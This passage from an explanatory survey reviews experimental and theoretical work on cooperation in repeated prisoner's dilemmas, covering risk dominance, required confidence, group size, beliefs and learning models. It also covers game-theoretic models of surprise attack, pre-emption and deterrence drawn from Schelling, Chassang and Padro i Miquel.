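The pooled averages alone do not show which condition matters. Games between the thresholds count as "equilibrium" in one comparison and as "not risk dominant" in the other, and both comparisons produce a large gap. The useful comparison treats those games as a separate group.

The cooperation rates here are calculated from the published percentages and numbers of subjects. In the 15th game, 24 of 144 subjects (17%) cooperated where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 50 of 220 (23%) where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 420 of 666 (63%) where it was both. In the seventh game, using only other researchers' data, the figures were 17 of 67 (25%), 23 of 108 (21%) and 260 of 466 (56%), respectively. In those data, making cooperation an equilibrium without making it risk dominant did not raise cooperation.

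Five versions of the game lie between the thresholds:

| δ | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation in the 7th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 20% |

The natural benchmark is the prisoner's dilemma played once. The pool has six versions of this one-shot game, each played repeatedly but against changing partners. By the seventh time, cooperation ranged from 5% to 42%, and it was highest where players gained little by defecting and lost little by being exploited. Cooperation averaged 20% across the one-shot versions and 17% across the five repeated games in the table. Dal Bó and Fréchette also conclude from the full analysis that cooperation rates in games between the thresholds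 are similar to those in one-shot games. Assuming cooperation wherever it is an equilibrium, as is common, would have given the wrong answer in all five games.

### Risk dominance is not enough

Meeting the stricter condition does not ensure that most people cooperate. Blonski and colleagues' experiment included a version with δ at 0.875, g at 0.5 and ℓ at 3.5. The risk-dominance threshold for this version is 0.8, so it meets the condition, and cooperation is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is at least 35% likely to cooperate. Yet only six of the 20 subjects cooperated in the seventh game. Breitmoser, using a larger set of subjects, reports a cooperation rate of 37% for the second half of the sessions.

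Meeting the condition still made some difference. With the same payoffs, cooperation was 5% when δ was 0.75, just below the threshold, and rose only to 30% when δ was 0.875. At that same δ, cooperation reached 86% when g and ℓ were both one third.

Cooperation is risk dominant in 19 of the 32 versions, but in eight of those 19, fewer than half the subjects cooperated in the seventh game. Practice did not reliably increase cooperation in the 2011 experiment. Cooperation was more common in the last repeated game than in the first in six of the nine sessions where it was risk dominant, and less common in the other three.

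To check whether subjects needed more time than a laboratory session allows, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model of how each subject's choices responded to earlier partners and used it to simulate up to 1,000 repeated games. With R at 48, simulated cooperation rose to almost 100% when δ was 3/4 but stayed at around 40% when δ was 1/2, even though cooperation is risk dominant in both cases. The forecast is only as reliable as the model, but it matched the observed averages to within about five percentage points.

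Dal Bó and Fréchette were surprised that people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma often did not settle on cooperation even when it was both better for everyone and risk dominant. In earlier experiments on one-shot coordination games such as the stag hunt, people usually settled on an equilibrium with both properties.

Breitmoser reports that cooperation occurs "systematically" almost exactly when δ reaches the risk-dominance threshold, by which he means that at least one of the two players cooperates in the first round in at least half of games. If strangers choose independently, that requires only about 30% of individuals to cooperate. His fitted curve implies that δ has to exceed the threshold by about 0.13 before half of individuals cooperate. This margin is a rough estimate, but it fits the pooled data fairly well.

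### A matter of degree

Required confidence predicts behaviour better than a yes-or-no test of risk dominance because it distinguishes games that pass narrowly from games that pass easily. In the 2011 experiment, with R at 48, cooperation was risk dominant at both values of δ. When δ was 1/2, a player needed 38% confidence, and the cooperation rate over all repeated games was 39%. When δ was 3/4, a player needed 16% confidence, and the cooperation rate was 85%.

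In that experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that required confidence predicted whether subjects cooperated in the first round of their last repeated game. When they added separate indicators for whether cooperation was an equilibrium and whether it was risk dominant, neither had a significant effect.

The threshold's role is clearer in the larger pool. By the 15th game, when cooperation was risk dominant, each additional ten percentage points of required confidence went with about 11 points less cooperation. When it was not risk dominant, cooperation was low throughout and required confidence had no significant effect, so a player who needed 60% confidence was not reliably more willing to cooperate than one who needed 80%. The estimates for the two ranges nearly meet at 50%, so cooperation seems to start rising at the risk-dominance threshold as required confidence falls, instead of jumping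 there.

Cooperation was high only far beyond that point. In the seventh game, it reached 70% in four of the 32 versions, and in all four a player needed less than 14% confidence that the other would cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. Even a threshold that low did not guarantee high cooperation. With δ at 0.95 and the R = 32 payoffs, cooperation was the better choice for anyone who thought the other player had at least a 10% chance of cooperating, but only 60% of subjects cooperated.

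Blonski and colleagues proposed a rival measure, the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold. Like required confidence, it shows whether a game meets the condition narrowly or easily. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not determine which measure predicts better, because in the seventh game the correlation between them was −0.92. In the games experimenters chose, a wide margin in δ nearly always came with a low required confidence. Separating the measures would require an experiment with payoffs for which they give different predictions.

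A few games in the pool have the same margin but different required confidence, and the results are inconclusive. The risk-dominance threshold depends only on the sum of g and ℓ, so it is 0.8 both when g and ℓ are each 2 and when g is 0.5 and ℓ is 3.5. With δ at 0.875, the margin is 0.075 in both games, while required confidence is 29% in the first and 35% in the second. Seven of 20 subjects cooperated in the first and six of 20 in the second. The order is as predicted from required confidence, but a difference of one person is too small to be evidence. With δ at 0.75, required confidence is 67% in the first game and 58% in the second, so the second should have had more cooperation, but it had 5%, against 32% in the first. Cooperation is not risk dominant in either game at this δ, and required confidence has little predictive value in such games.

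Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer required confidence for its theoretical properties, which are a good reason to use it but not evidence that it predicts better.

### Later re-analyses

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) extended the result to games that the earlier pool left out, in which the players know in advance which round is the last. They pooled experiments on these games and found that the payoffs and the length of the game significantly affected how often people cooperated at the start. Required confidence accounted for an important part of this effect, so it has some predictive value even where standard theory says that cooperation is not an equilibrium.

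The theory has more trouble explaining cooperation in games with errors. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, the computer sometimes changed a subject's chosen action, so a player who meant to cooperate could end up defecting. Many subjects seemed to use strategies like Tit for Tat, but whether Tit for Tat was risk dominant did not help to explain how much they cooperated. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues re-examined the data with a similar strategy called Payback, which, unlike Tit for Tat, can be part of an equilibrium when errors occur. Payback accounted for most of the earlier support for Tit for Tat. The 2012 test may therefore have failed because it calculated risk dominance for a strategy that few subjects were using.

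Neither study gives a reason to reverse the pooled finding, but the dispute over errors limits where it applies. When both players see exactly what the other did, Grim and Tit for Tat give the same threshold, so it hardly matters which one people have in mind. When a defection might be an accident, the confidence a player needs to cooperate depends on how the other side would respond to that defection.

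## Doubt about the other player as the cause

Experimenters set the payoffs and the chance of another round, then calculate how confident a player would need to be in the other player to cooperate. A subject who defects when the sucker's loss is high may doubt the other player, but she may also hate being exploited or have lost money by cooperating in earlier games. Any of these would produce the correlation in the pooled data. To test whether doubt is the cause, researchers have increased the number of other players without changing the payoffs, asked subjects what they expect, and replaced the other player with a computer whose strategy the subjects know.

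### More people to doubt

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) varied the number of players. In their game, each player cooperates or defects and then learns only whether all the others cooperated. Everyone earns $20 a round if all cooperate and $11 if all defect. Defecting always earns $X more than cooperating, so the temptation gain and the sucker's loss both equal x = X/9 when normalised by the $9 difference between those payoffs.

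Cooperating therefore costs x in the first round whatever the others do. If all the others play Grim, it also brings a gain of δ/(1 − δ) from later rounds. Let Q be the probability that they all do. Cooperating pays when

Q ≥ x(1 − δ)/δ.

With δ at 3/4 and X at $9, Q must be at least one third. In a two-player game, this means a player must think the other is at least one-third likely to cooperate. In a four-player game, one third is still enough if she expects the other three to all do the same thing. If she expects each to decide independently and to cooperate with probability p, then p³ must be at least one third, so p must be at least 0.69. Cutting X to $1 lowers the minimum Q to 1/27, which lowers the minimum p to one third with four players. With ten players and X still at $1, the minimum p is 0.69.

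The experiment tested these four combinations with 252 University of Pittsburgh students, who each played 20 repeated games. The cooperation rates come from the last five games.

| Players | X | Required confidence if the others act as one | Required confidence if they choose independently | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
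| 4 | $9 | 33% | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 4% | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 4% | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

With X at $9, increasing the number of players from two to four nearly eliminated cooperation, although subjects saw the same payoff table in both games. A dislike of being exploited cannot easily explain this, because being exploited cost the same in both.

Cooperation in later rounds follows the measure of required confidence that assumes the other players choose independently. In the two games where that measure is 33%, later cooperation was 45% and 41%. Boczoń and colleagues estimate that raising it from 33% to 69% lowered later cooperation by 29 percentage points, compared with the fall of 21 points implied by the pooled two-player data. The measure that treats the other players as a block had a much smaller effect, about 12 points compared with the 35 implied by the pooled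 data, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

The independent version fits first-round choices less well. It implies equal cooperation in the first and third games, but the rates were 50% and 79%. More subjects seem to have been willing to try cooperating when it cost only $1, and some of them cooperated whatever happened. Required confidence therefore predicts whether a group keeps cooperating better than it predicts whether its members try. In two-player games, trying to cooperate and continuing to cooperate go together, so earlier experiments could not separate them.

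Adding players also changes what subjects experience. Four players who each cooperate half the time will all cooperate in only one round in 16. In the four-player game with X at $9, all four members of a group cooperated in only one of 1,145 rounds. A subject could have learned from those results to defect, without ever considering the others' intentions.

Another treatment required only two of four players to cooperate, so at any given rate of individual cooperation, groups should have succeeded more often than pairs. But each player now had to guess who would cooperate and who would leave it to others, and with X at $9, Grim was never the better choice, whatever a player believed about the others. Groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, against 36% for pairs. The theory of strategic uncertainty predicts this, although a wish to let others bear the cost would have a similar effect. The theory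 also implies that these groups should have done worse than groups that needed all four players to cooperate, but they did better.

Evidence on communication supports this explanation more directly. When the four players could exchange messages before a game with X at $9, almost all cooperated in the first round.

### Asking subjects what they expect

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) measured doubt directly. Its 302 subjects played either a game of exactly eight rounds or one with a δ of 7/8. After four repeated games, the experimenters began asking in every round how likely the other player was to cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 100, and rewarded accurate answers. In the game without a fixed end, g was 1 and ℓ about 1.42, which gives a required confidence of about 19%.

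In that game, 94% of subjects who put the chance of the other player cooperating above 50% opened by cooperating, compared with 39% of those who put it below 50%. The link was weaker in the eight-round game, where the figures were 87% and 55%.

On average, beliefs were close to the truth, but subjects in the game without a fixed end underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 percentage points, and the error had not disappeared by the late games. When subjects cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, they did revise their beliefs, lowering their estimate of cooperation in the next round by more than 40 points on average.

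Subjects also continued to differ in what they expected of other players. Aoyagi and colleagues used each subject's choices to estimate which strategy they were following, and their reported beliefs to estimate which strategies they expected to meet. Those who always defected seemed to expect everyone else to do the same. Those who played Grim put the share of other Grim players at 80%, while those who played Tit for Tat put it at 28%. Most types of player had chosen the best strategy, or close to it, given their beliefs. These differences in belief can last because the common cooperative strategies look identical as long as both players cooperate, so subjects rarely see anything that would correct them. In *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024), subjects chose from a list of ten strategies and reported their beliefs about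 the same ten. Aoyagi and colleagues describe the results as in line with their own.

These figures are limited evidence that doubt caused defection, because subjects reported their belief for each round after choosing their action. Some defectors may have named a low number because they had just defected. People also tend to assume that others resemble them, and Aoyagi and colleagues found signs of this, though not among players of the most common strategies. Pessimists defected more, but not necessarily at the threshold the theory predicts. A subject could report a belief of 30% and still defect, although cooperation required only 19% confidence.

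### An opponent with a known strategy

Duffy and colleagues ran an experiment that removed doubt about the other player. They told 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, that their opponent was a computer playing Grim, tested their understanding of this, and showed them in every round what the computer was about to do. Each student played 24 repeated games, four at each of six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. The temptation gain was 1, so the best plan was to cooperate in every round when δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round when it was below.

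First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, a much steeper rise than the pooled data on human pairs would suggest. In a roughly comparable version by Blonski and colleagues, people played each other with the same temptation gain, a slightly higher δ and a sucker's loss of 8, and nobody cooperated in the seventh game. The temptation to defect was no greater there, but a cooperator could be exploited. That could not happen in the first round against the computer, because it played Grim, which starts by cooperating.

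The students often chose badly even though they knew how the other player would act. About 65% of all choices were optimal, and only two of the 100 students played optimally throughout. At a δ of 0.7, nearly a quarter still opened with defection. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which earns nothing against Grim. Others cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning responded more to δ. Lower scorers were influenced by how patient they considered themselves, which had no bearing on the best choice.

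Some of the defection between human players is therefore probably error, and would remain even if they trusted each other completely. The steeper rise also cannot be attributed entirely to the removal of doubt, because playing a computer also removes concern for the other person's earnings, and students who saw six values of δ in one session may have paid more attention to δ than subjects who see only one value.

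### Learning from earlier partners

In ordinary experiments, subjects learn about the other players from earlier games. In the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that a subject whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game the same way. A likely explanation is that subjects treat each partner as a sample of the people in the room. Gratitude is a less likely explanation, because the next partner was probably a different person.

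Subjects were also six percentage points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five. This is harder to explain as a change in beliefs about other people, since chance alone decides how long a game lasts. Most subjects also know roughly how many rounds to expect. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest the effect comes either from the minority who don't, or from subjects revising their overall opinion of whether cooperating is worthwhile.

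These effects can push similar groups towards opposite outcomes. Suppose a game requires 50% confidence, and everyone in two separate rooms starts out believing that about half the others will cooperate. In the first room, the early draws happen to pair cooperators with each other. They become more confident and keep cooperating, which makes their later partners more confident too. In the second room, the cooperators happen to meet defectors, their confidence falls below 50%, and they stop cooperating. Before long, people in both rooms see their beliefs confirmed. If the game had required only 10% confidence, a few early meetings with defectors would have made little difference.

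Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, simulated a similar process. In their model, the probability that a player opens a game with cooperation is

1/(1 + e^−z), where z = −0.268 + 1.291Δ + E.

Δ is the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold, and E is the player's accumulated experience, which starts at zero. After each game, the player multiplies her total payoff by 0.182. She adds the result to E if she opened with cooperation and subtracts it if she opened with defection. After the first round, all players follow the same version of Breitmoser's Semi-Grim pattern.

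Three players who begin with identical habits can look like different types after a single game. Suppose g and ℓ are both 2, δ is 0.8, exactly at the risk-dominance threshold, and every player starts with a 43% chance of opening with cooperation. The first game lasts five rounds. A player who cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner earns 5, and her chance rises to 66%. A player who exploits her partner in the first round, after which both defect, earns 3, and her chance falls to 31%. Her partner loses 2, and his chance falls to 35%.

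Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted the model to 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants, each time predicting sessions left out of the fitting. Compared with guessing the same cooperation rate for every session, the model reduced the squared error by 73%, and a simple regression on Δ reduced it by 63%. When they left whole categories of games out of the fitting and predicted those, the reductions were 80% and 71%. Replacing Δ with required confidence made the predictions slightly less accurate. This is modest evidence for Blonski and colleagues' measure, which the earlier pooled data could not distinguish from required confidence.

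By the last game of a session, learning accounted for about 88% of the predicted variation between treatments, and the direct effect of Δ accounted for the rest. For players without experience, raising Δ from zero to 0.3 increases the chance of cooperation only from 43% to 53%.

They then extended the simulations to 10,000 repeated games, far more than any laboratory session could hold. Cooperation ended up low when δ was below the risk-dominance threshold and high when it was far above. For intermediate values of Δ, simulated sessions still differed widely after this many games, with the middle 90% ranging from no cooperation to 79%. An experiment with only a few sessions in this range could therefore give a badly misleading average.

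### Learning without beliefs

The players in this model have no beliefs about each other and repeat whatever has earned them good payoffs. When Δ is large, cooperation spreads because opening with cooperation earns more on average in a mixed group of cooperators and defectors. The sucker's loss and the temptation gain would therefore matter even to people who never considered what the other player was thinking.

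Studies of learning algorithms support the same conclusion. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) describes simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma played by Q-learning programs, which adjust their choices according to past rewards. Ideas from evolutionary game theory predicted when pairs of these programs would cooperate, and the simulation results also helped to predict cooperation between people. Boczoń and colleagues report that they reproduced their main results, including those for groups of more than two, with the kind of algorithms companies use to set prices.

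Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tested a model in which players form beliefs about how many others play Tit for Tat rather than Always Defect, and usually choose the better reply. This model reduced the error by only 63%. When players instead learned from rewards but still chose among a few fixed strategies, the reduction was only 66%. Most of the belief model's disadvantage therefore seems to come from the fixed strategies rather than from the beliefs.

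Strategic risk clearly affects cooperation, since changing the number of players changed behaviour even when the payoffs stayed the same. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from conscious doubt about the other players and how much from trial and error. The difference matters most for people who face the choice only once or twice. They have no past rewards to learn from, and subjects in their first repeated game followed risk dominance only loosely.

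### Defections that may be accidents

Mistakes in carrying out a choice create a further kind of doubt, because a player who sees a defection cannot tell whether the other side meant it. If each of two cooperating players has a 5% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, they have only a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake, so two Grim players would usually end up punishing each other for an accident.

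In the 2012 experiment with such errors, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found no evidence that the risk dominance of Tit for Tat explained the pattern of cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues found that risk dominance could explain it when calculated for Payback instead. Their reply makes the 2012 result compatible with the theory, but it is weaker as confirmation because they tested Payback on the same data that had failed to support Tit for Tat. A new experiment with Payback specified beforehand would be more convincing.

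### Experience that does not carry over

If confidence comes from experience, a group that has just cooperated should bring that confidence to its next game. *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2017) tested this with 140 Pittsburgh students in 14 groups of ten. Two players who cooperated earned 20 points each, and two who defected earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned T and the cooperator earned nothing. With T at 10 or 15, the game in each round was a stag hunt, and with T at 25 or 30, it was a prisoner's dilemma. Each group played one game for about 30 rounds, then the other, then the first again.

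| Order of games | Cooperation, first stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Success in the stag hunt never carried over to the prisoner's dilemma. As soon as T rose to 30, the groups in the second row, which had cooperated 99% of the time, expected on average that 49% of the others would cooperate in the next round, and 40% of them cooperated themselves. Failure usually did not carry over either, as only two of the 14 groups seemed to take a habit of defection from one game into the other.

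Players who only remembered how cooperative others had been, or who repeated whatever had earned them most, would not have changed their behavior so suddenly. The subjects seem to have looked at the new payoffs and realized that the other players would see them too. That is close to the reasoning behind risk dominance, but it leaves less room for past cooperation to build trust.

But the design made cooperation in the dilemma unusually hard. Duffy and Fehr changed everyone's partner after every round, so a player could punish only her next partner, not the one who had defected on her. With a fixed partner and the same 5/6 chance of another round, the dilemma with T at 30 would require only 20% confidence. The groups might have kept cooperating in a game where cooperation was easier to sustain. Duffy and Fehr cite an earlier experiment by Knez and Camerer in which successful coordination in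 one game did increase cooperation in a later prisoner's dilemma.

Boczoń and colleagues found that trust lasted a little longer when they changed the number of players halfway through a session and kept X at $9. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18% to 60%. When pairs became groups of four, first-round cooperation stayed high at first, then fell to 17% by the end of the session as the subjects gained experience.

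## Fear of surprise attack in models of war and peace

A government that prefers peace to war may still attack if it expects its rival to attack first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could build on each other until two sides that both wanted peace went to war. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), where Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Two business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem.

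### When fear multiplies

Schelling first tried a model in which both sides calculate correctly. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and in his main example h is 0.5. Each side also has some probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps by mistake or irrationally, and both sides know these probabilities.

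If P is 0.2, a side that holds back expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and a side that attacks expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Holding back is better as long as P is below 1 − h, which is 0.5 here. Below that limit, the chance of an attack stays at P. If P is above the limit for either side, both sides are certain to attack. In this model, mutual suspicion therefore either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war inevitable, whereas Schelling had expected it to raise a small risk to a larger one.

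This result depends on his assumption that both sides will choose peace whenever it is the best outcome for both, which amounts to payoff dominance. Schelling admitted that the assumption was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. In this game, the confidence a side needs in its rival's restraint equals h. If h were 0.9, each side would have to be 90% sure that the other would not attack, yet Schelling's players would choose peace if P were 0.05.

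Fears do multiply in his second model, where each side relies on a warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can set off an attack. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely makes its system more sensitive. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival makes its own system more sensitive too. Depending on the model's parameters, this process may settle down or keep escalating. Even if it settles, both sides would be safer if both had chosen less sensitive systems.

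### Predatory and pre-emptive incentives

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) showed that fear can lead to war without false alarms or irrational attacks. In the model, two groups decide in each period whether to attack. As long as both are peaceful, each receives a benefit π and the game continues. The first attack by either side ends the peace permanently, and each side receives a single payoff representing its entire outcome from the war.

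| A group's own choice | The other is peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | π, and the game continues | S |
| Attack | F | W |

A side's payoff is F if it strikes first, W if both sides strike at the same time, and S if it suffers a surprise attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that F > W > S. If peace lasts forever, its total value is π/(1 − δ), where π is the payoff from each period of peace and δ again stands for patience.

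A group can have two motives for attacking. The predatory incentive, F − π/(1 − δ), is what it gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive incentive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack. A group with no wish to exploit a peaceful rival can still have a strong pre-emptive incentive.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma fits this model if both players punish a defection by defecting forever. In the normalised units used earlier, π is 1, F is 1 + g, W is 0 and S is −ℓ. The temptation gain g therefore determines the predatory incentive for a given δ, and the sucker's loss ℓ is the pre-emptive incentive.

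If both sides know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, and so on, peace is an equilibrium when

π/(1 − δ) ≥ F.

W and S don't matter here, just as the sucker's loss doesn't matter in the equilibrium condition for the repeated game.

### What small differences in information do

Two governments rarely have exactly the same information. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, developed the global-games approach, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two choices each, as the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly ruling out choices that cannot be best leaves only the risk-dominant one.

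For example, suppose F is 8, W is 3 and S is −1, and each government has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of V, the value of continued peace. A government attacks if it is sure that V is below 8, because attacking is then better whatever its rival does.

A government whose estimate is just above 8 would prefer peace if it could rely on its rival. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be below 8 as above it, and if it is below 8, the rival attacks. Holding back is therefore worth (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5 on average, while attacking is worth (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5, so this government attacks too.

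Its rival can work this out, so governments with slightly higher estimates also have reason to attack. The cut-off for attacking keeps rising until peace is valuable enough to justify holding back when there is an even chance that the rival will attack. This requires (V − 1)/2 to be at least 5.5, so V must be at least 12.

Better intelligence brings the two governments' estimates closer together but doesn't solve the problem, because a government at the cut-off still cannot tell whether its own estimate is the higher one. The even chance that Harsanyi and Selten used to define risk dominance therefore follows here from the information each government has.

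Chassang and Padro i Miquel added errors of this kind to their model by letting the benefit of peace vary randomly from period to period. They then made the errors vanishingly small, and after that made the variation vanish too, so that the benefit was almost always close to π. They found that peace between equal rivals survives if

π/(1 − δ) − F > W − S.

The left side is what a group loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is what it loses by failing to attack an aggressive one. This is the risk-dominance condition for a single choice between attacking now and keeping the peace forever. If the left side is smaller, immediate war is the only equilibrium that survives.

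Suppose π is 1, δ is 0.9, F is 8 and W is 3. Lasting peace is worth 10, so it is an equilibrium however bad a surprise attack would be for the victim. Whether it survives small differences in information depends on S:

| | S = 2 | S = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from attacking a peaceful rival, 10 − F | 2 | 2 |
| Pre-emptive incentive, W − S | 1 | 4 |
| Required confidence in the rival's restraint | 33% | 67% |
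| Lowest π at which peace is an equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| π above which peace survives private errors | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Does peace survive when π = 1? | Yes | No |

The governments' gain from aggression is the same small amount in both columns. Peace fails in the second only because a surprise attack would hurt its victim more. The pre-emptive incentive prevents peace even though, when the errors are tiny, one side almost never attacks while the other is peaceful.

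Meeting the condition does not guarantee peace. Since W is greater than S, a group that expects an attack always does better by attacking, so constant readiness to attack remains an equilibrium however valuable peace is. Van Damme and Carlsson rule out every equilibrium but one because their theorem covers games in which, for each choice, some possible payoffs make it best whatever the other player does. The war model does not meet this requirement, because no benefit of peace is large enough to make holding back the best response to an attack.

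The order in which the errors and the random variation disappear also matters. Because the errors vanish first, each government always learns much more from its private estimate than from what both sides know in common. Two governments that relied mainly on the same public facts would have less reason to worry about the difference between their estimates.

### When more weapons make peace less stable

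The usual argument for deterrence is that weapons discourage attacks by making war worse for everyone. This argument holds in this model if both sides have full common knowledge. When two equal groups both add weapons, F falls, so a smaller benefit of peace is enough to prevent an attack.

With private errors, peace survives only if it is worth more than F + W − S, and extra weapons can raise this total. Suppose new weapons reduce F from 8 to 7, W from 3 to 2 and S from 2 to −2. Attacking a peaceful rival becomes less attractive, but the pre-emptive incentive, W − S, rises from 1 to 4. If peace is worth 10, it no longer survives, because the total rises from 9 to 11 and the required confidence from 33% to 57%. In general, weapons are destabilising when they reduce the victim's payoff, S, by more than they reduce F and W combined.

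To see which weapons do this, Chassang and Padro i Miquel model the two groups fighting over a prize. Each group's probability of winning equals its share of all the weapons, and each suffers damage that depends on the other's stock. Surprise makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less effective.

An invented example shows how the effect can change direction. The prize is worth 10, and surprise doubles the attacker's effective stock and halves the victim's. An effective stock below 100 does 1 unit of damage, and a larger one does 9.

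| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Peace is an equilibrium if worth at least | Peace survives private errors if worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 60 | 7 | 4 | −7 | 7 | 18 |
| 250 | −1 | −4 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

With 60 weapons each, only a surprise attacker can do heavy damage, so each side has a strong reason to avoid being the victim. Striking by surprise protects the attacker much less when each side has 250, because even a weakened victim can do heavy damage in return. If peace is worth 12, it survives with 40 or 250 weapons each, but not with 60.

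Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile two common views, that nuclear weapons helped to prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They do not test the explanation against data, and they acknowledge that the model can produce different patterns depending on how damage rises with the number of weapons. The model is better evidence that the simple case for deterrence is incomplete than that any particular weapon is dangerous.

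The reassuring result for very destructive weapons also depends on the victim being able to retaliate. If a first strike could disarm the victim completely, the attacker would have nothing to fear from the victim's weapons, however many there were before the strike. Baliga and Sjöström (2017) similarly say in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that nuclear weapons give little first-mover advantage if each side can still strike back.

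Defensive weapons also have mixed effects. In 2008, Russia and China condemned American plans for missile defence as destabilising, while the United States maintained that a shield only limited the damage from an incoming strike. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) partly supports both positions. A shield makes its owner less afraid of a surprise attack, which reduces the pre-emptive incentive. But it also protects its owner from retaliation if the owner attacks first.

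For patient governments, the protection from retaliation usually matters more. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the shield saves its owner 1 unit in every period of war. The shield adds 9 to the owner's payoff from striking first, because it works throughout the war that follows. It reduces the incentive to pre-empt only by what it saves in the opening period, since later fighting is the same whoever began it. A shield can still help peace if it is far more useful against a surprise attack than in the rest of the war.

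### Unequal rivals

Inequality between rivals always makes peace harder under common knowledge, because the stronger side has more to gain from attacking, but it can make peace easier when the rivals' information contains private errors. When the rivals differ, the risk-dominance test compares products, as it did for the hunters. Peace survives if each side would lose by attacking a peaceful rival and the product of those losses is greater than the product of the two sides' pre-emptive incentives.

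Great inequality between two groups can reduce both sides' incentive to pre-empt. An overwhelmingly strong group wins almost the whole prize even if its rival strikes first. A very weak group loses almost everything whether or not it strikes first, so it gains little by doing so. Because the test multiplies the two incentives, the danger can nearly vanish when the weak group has almost no reason to pre-empt, even if the strong group still has some fear of a first strike.

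In the example with 60 weapons on each side, peace had to be worth more than 18. If one side keeps its 60 weapons while the other's stock grows without limit, this threshold falls towards 9, the stronger side's payoff from attacking first. The weaker side's weapons still matter because they determine that payoff. If those weapons could do 5 units of damage instead of 1 after a surprise attack, peace would need to be worth only 5.

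Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that attempts to equalise two hostile groups may be misguided, but that completely disarming the weaker side is not the safest arrangement either. Their proof compares equal rivals with an extreme imbalance, so it does not establish that a moderate lead helps. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a different model, which suggests that when an established power starts out much stronger than a rising one, a small gain by the rising power increases the risk of conflict. The risk falls again once the rising power is strong enough to make its rival cautious.

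### Fear in other games

The same reasoning applies whenever two parties benefit from staying together but either can leave. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) studies a general class of such games. An earlier version, in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007), includes a business partnership whose returns vary over time. A partner who stays when the other leaves loses C. If both partners know the current return exactly, C does not affect the lowest return at which they can stay together, but if each has only a private estimate, a higher C makes the partnership harder to sustain.

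Chassang treats each period as a single game in which the payoff for staying includes the expected value of the future partnership, then applies van Damme and Carlsson's result to that game. Several equilibria can remain because the value of the future depends on what the partners expect. If they expect to stay together through difficult periods, the partnership is worth more, so staying is more likely to be risk dominant now. Expecting to part at the first difficulty makes the partnership worth less, and can also be self-fulfilling. Private information narrows the range of possible outcomes, but not always to a single one.

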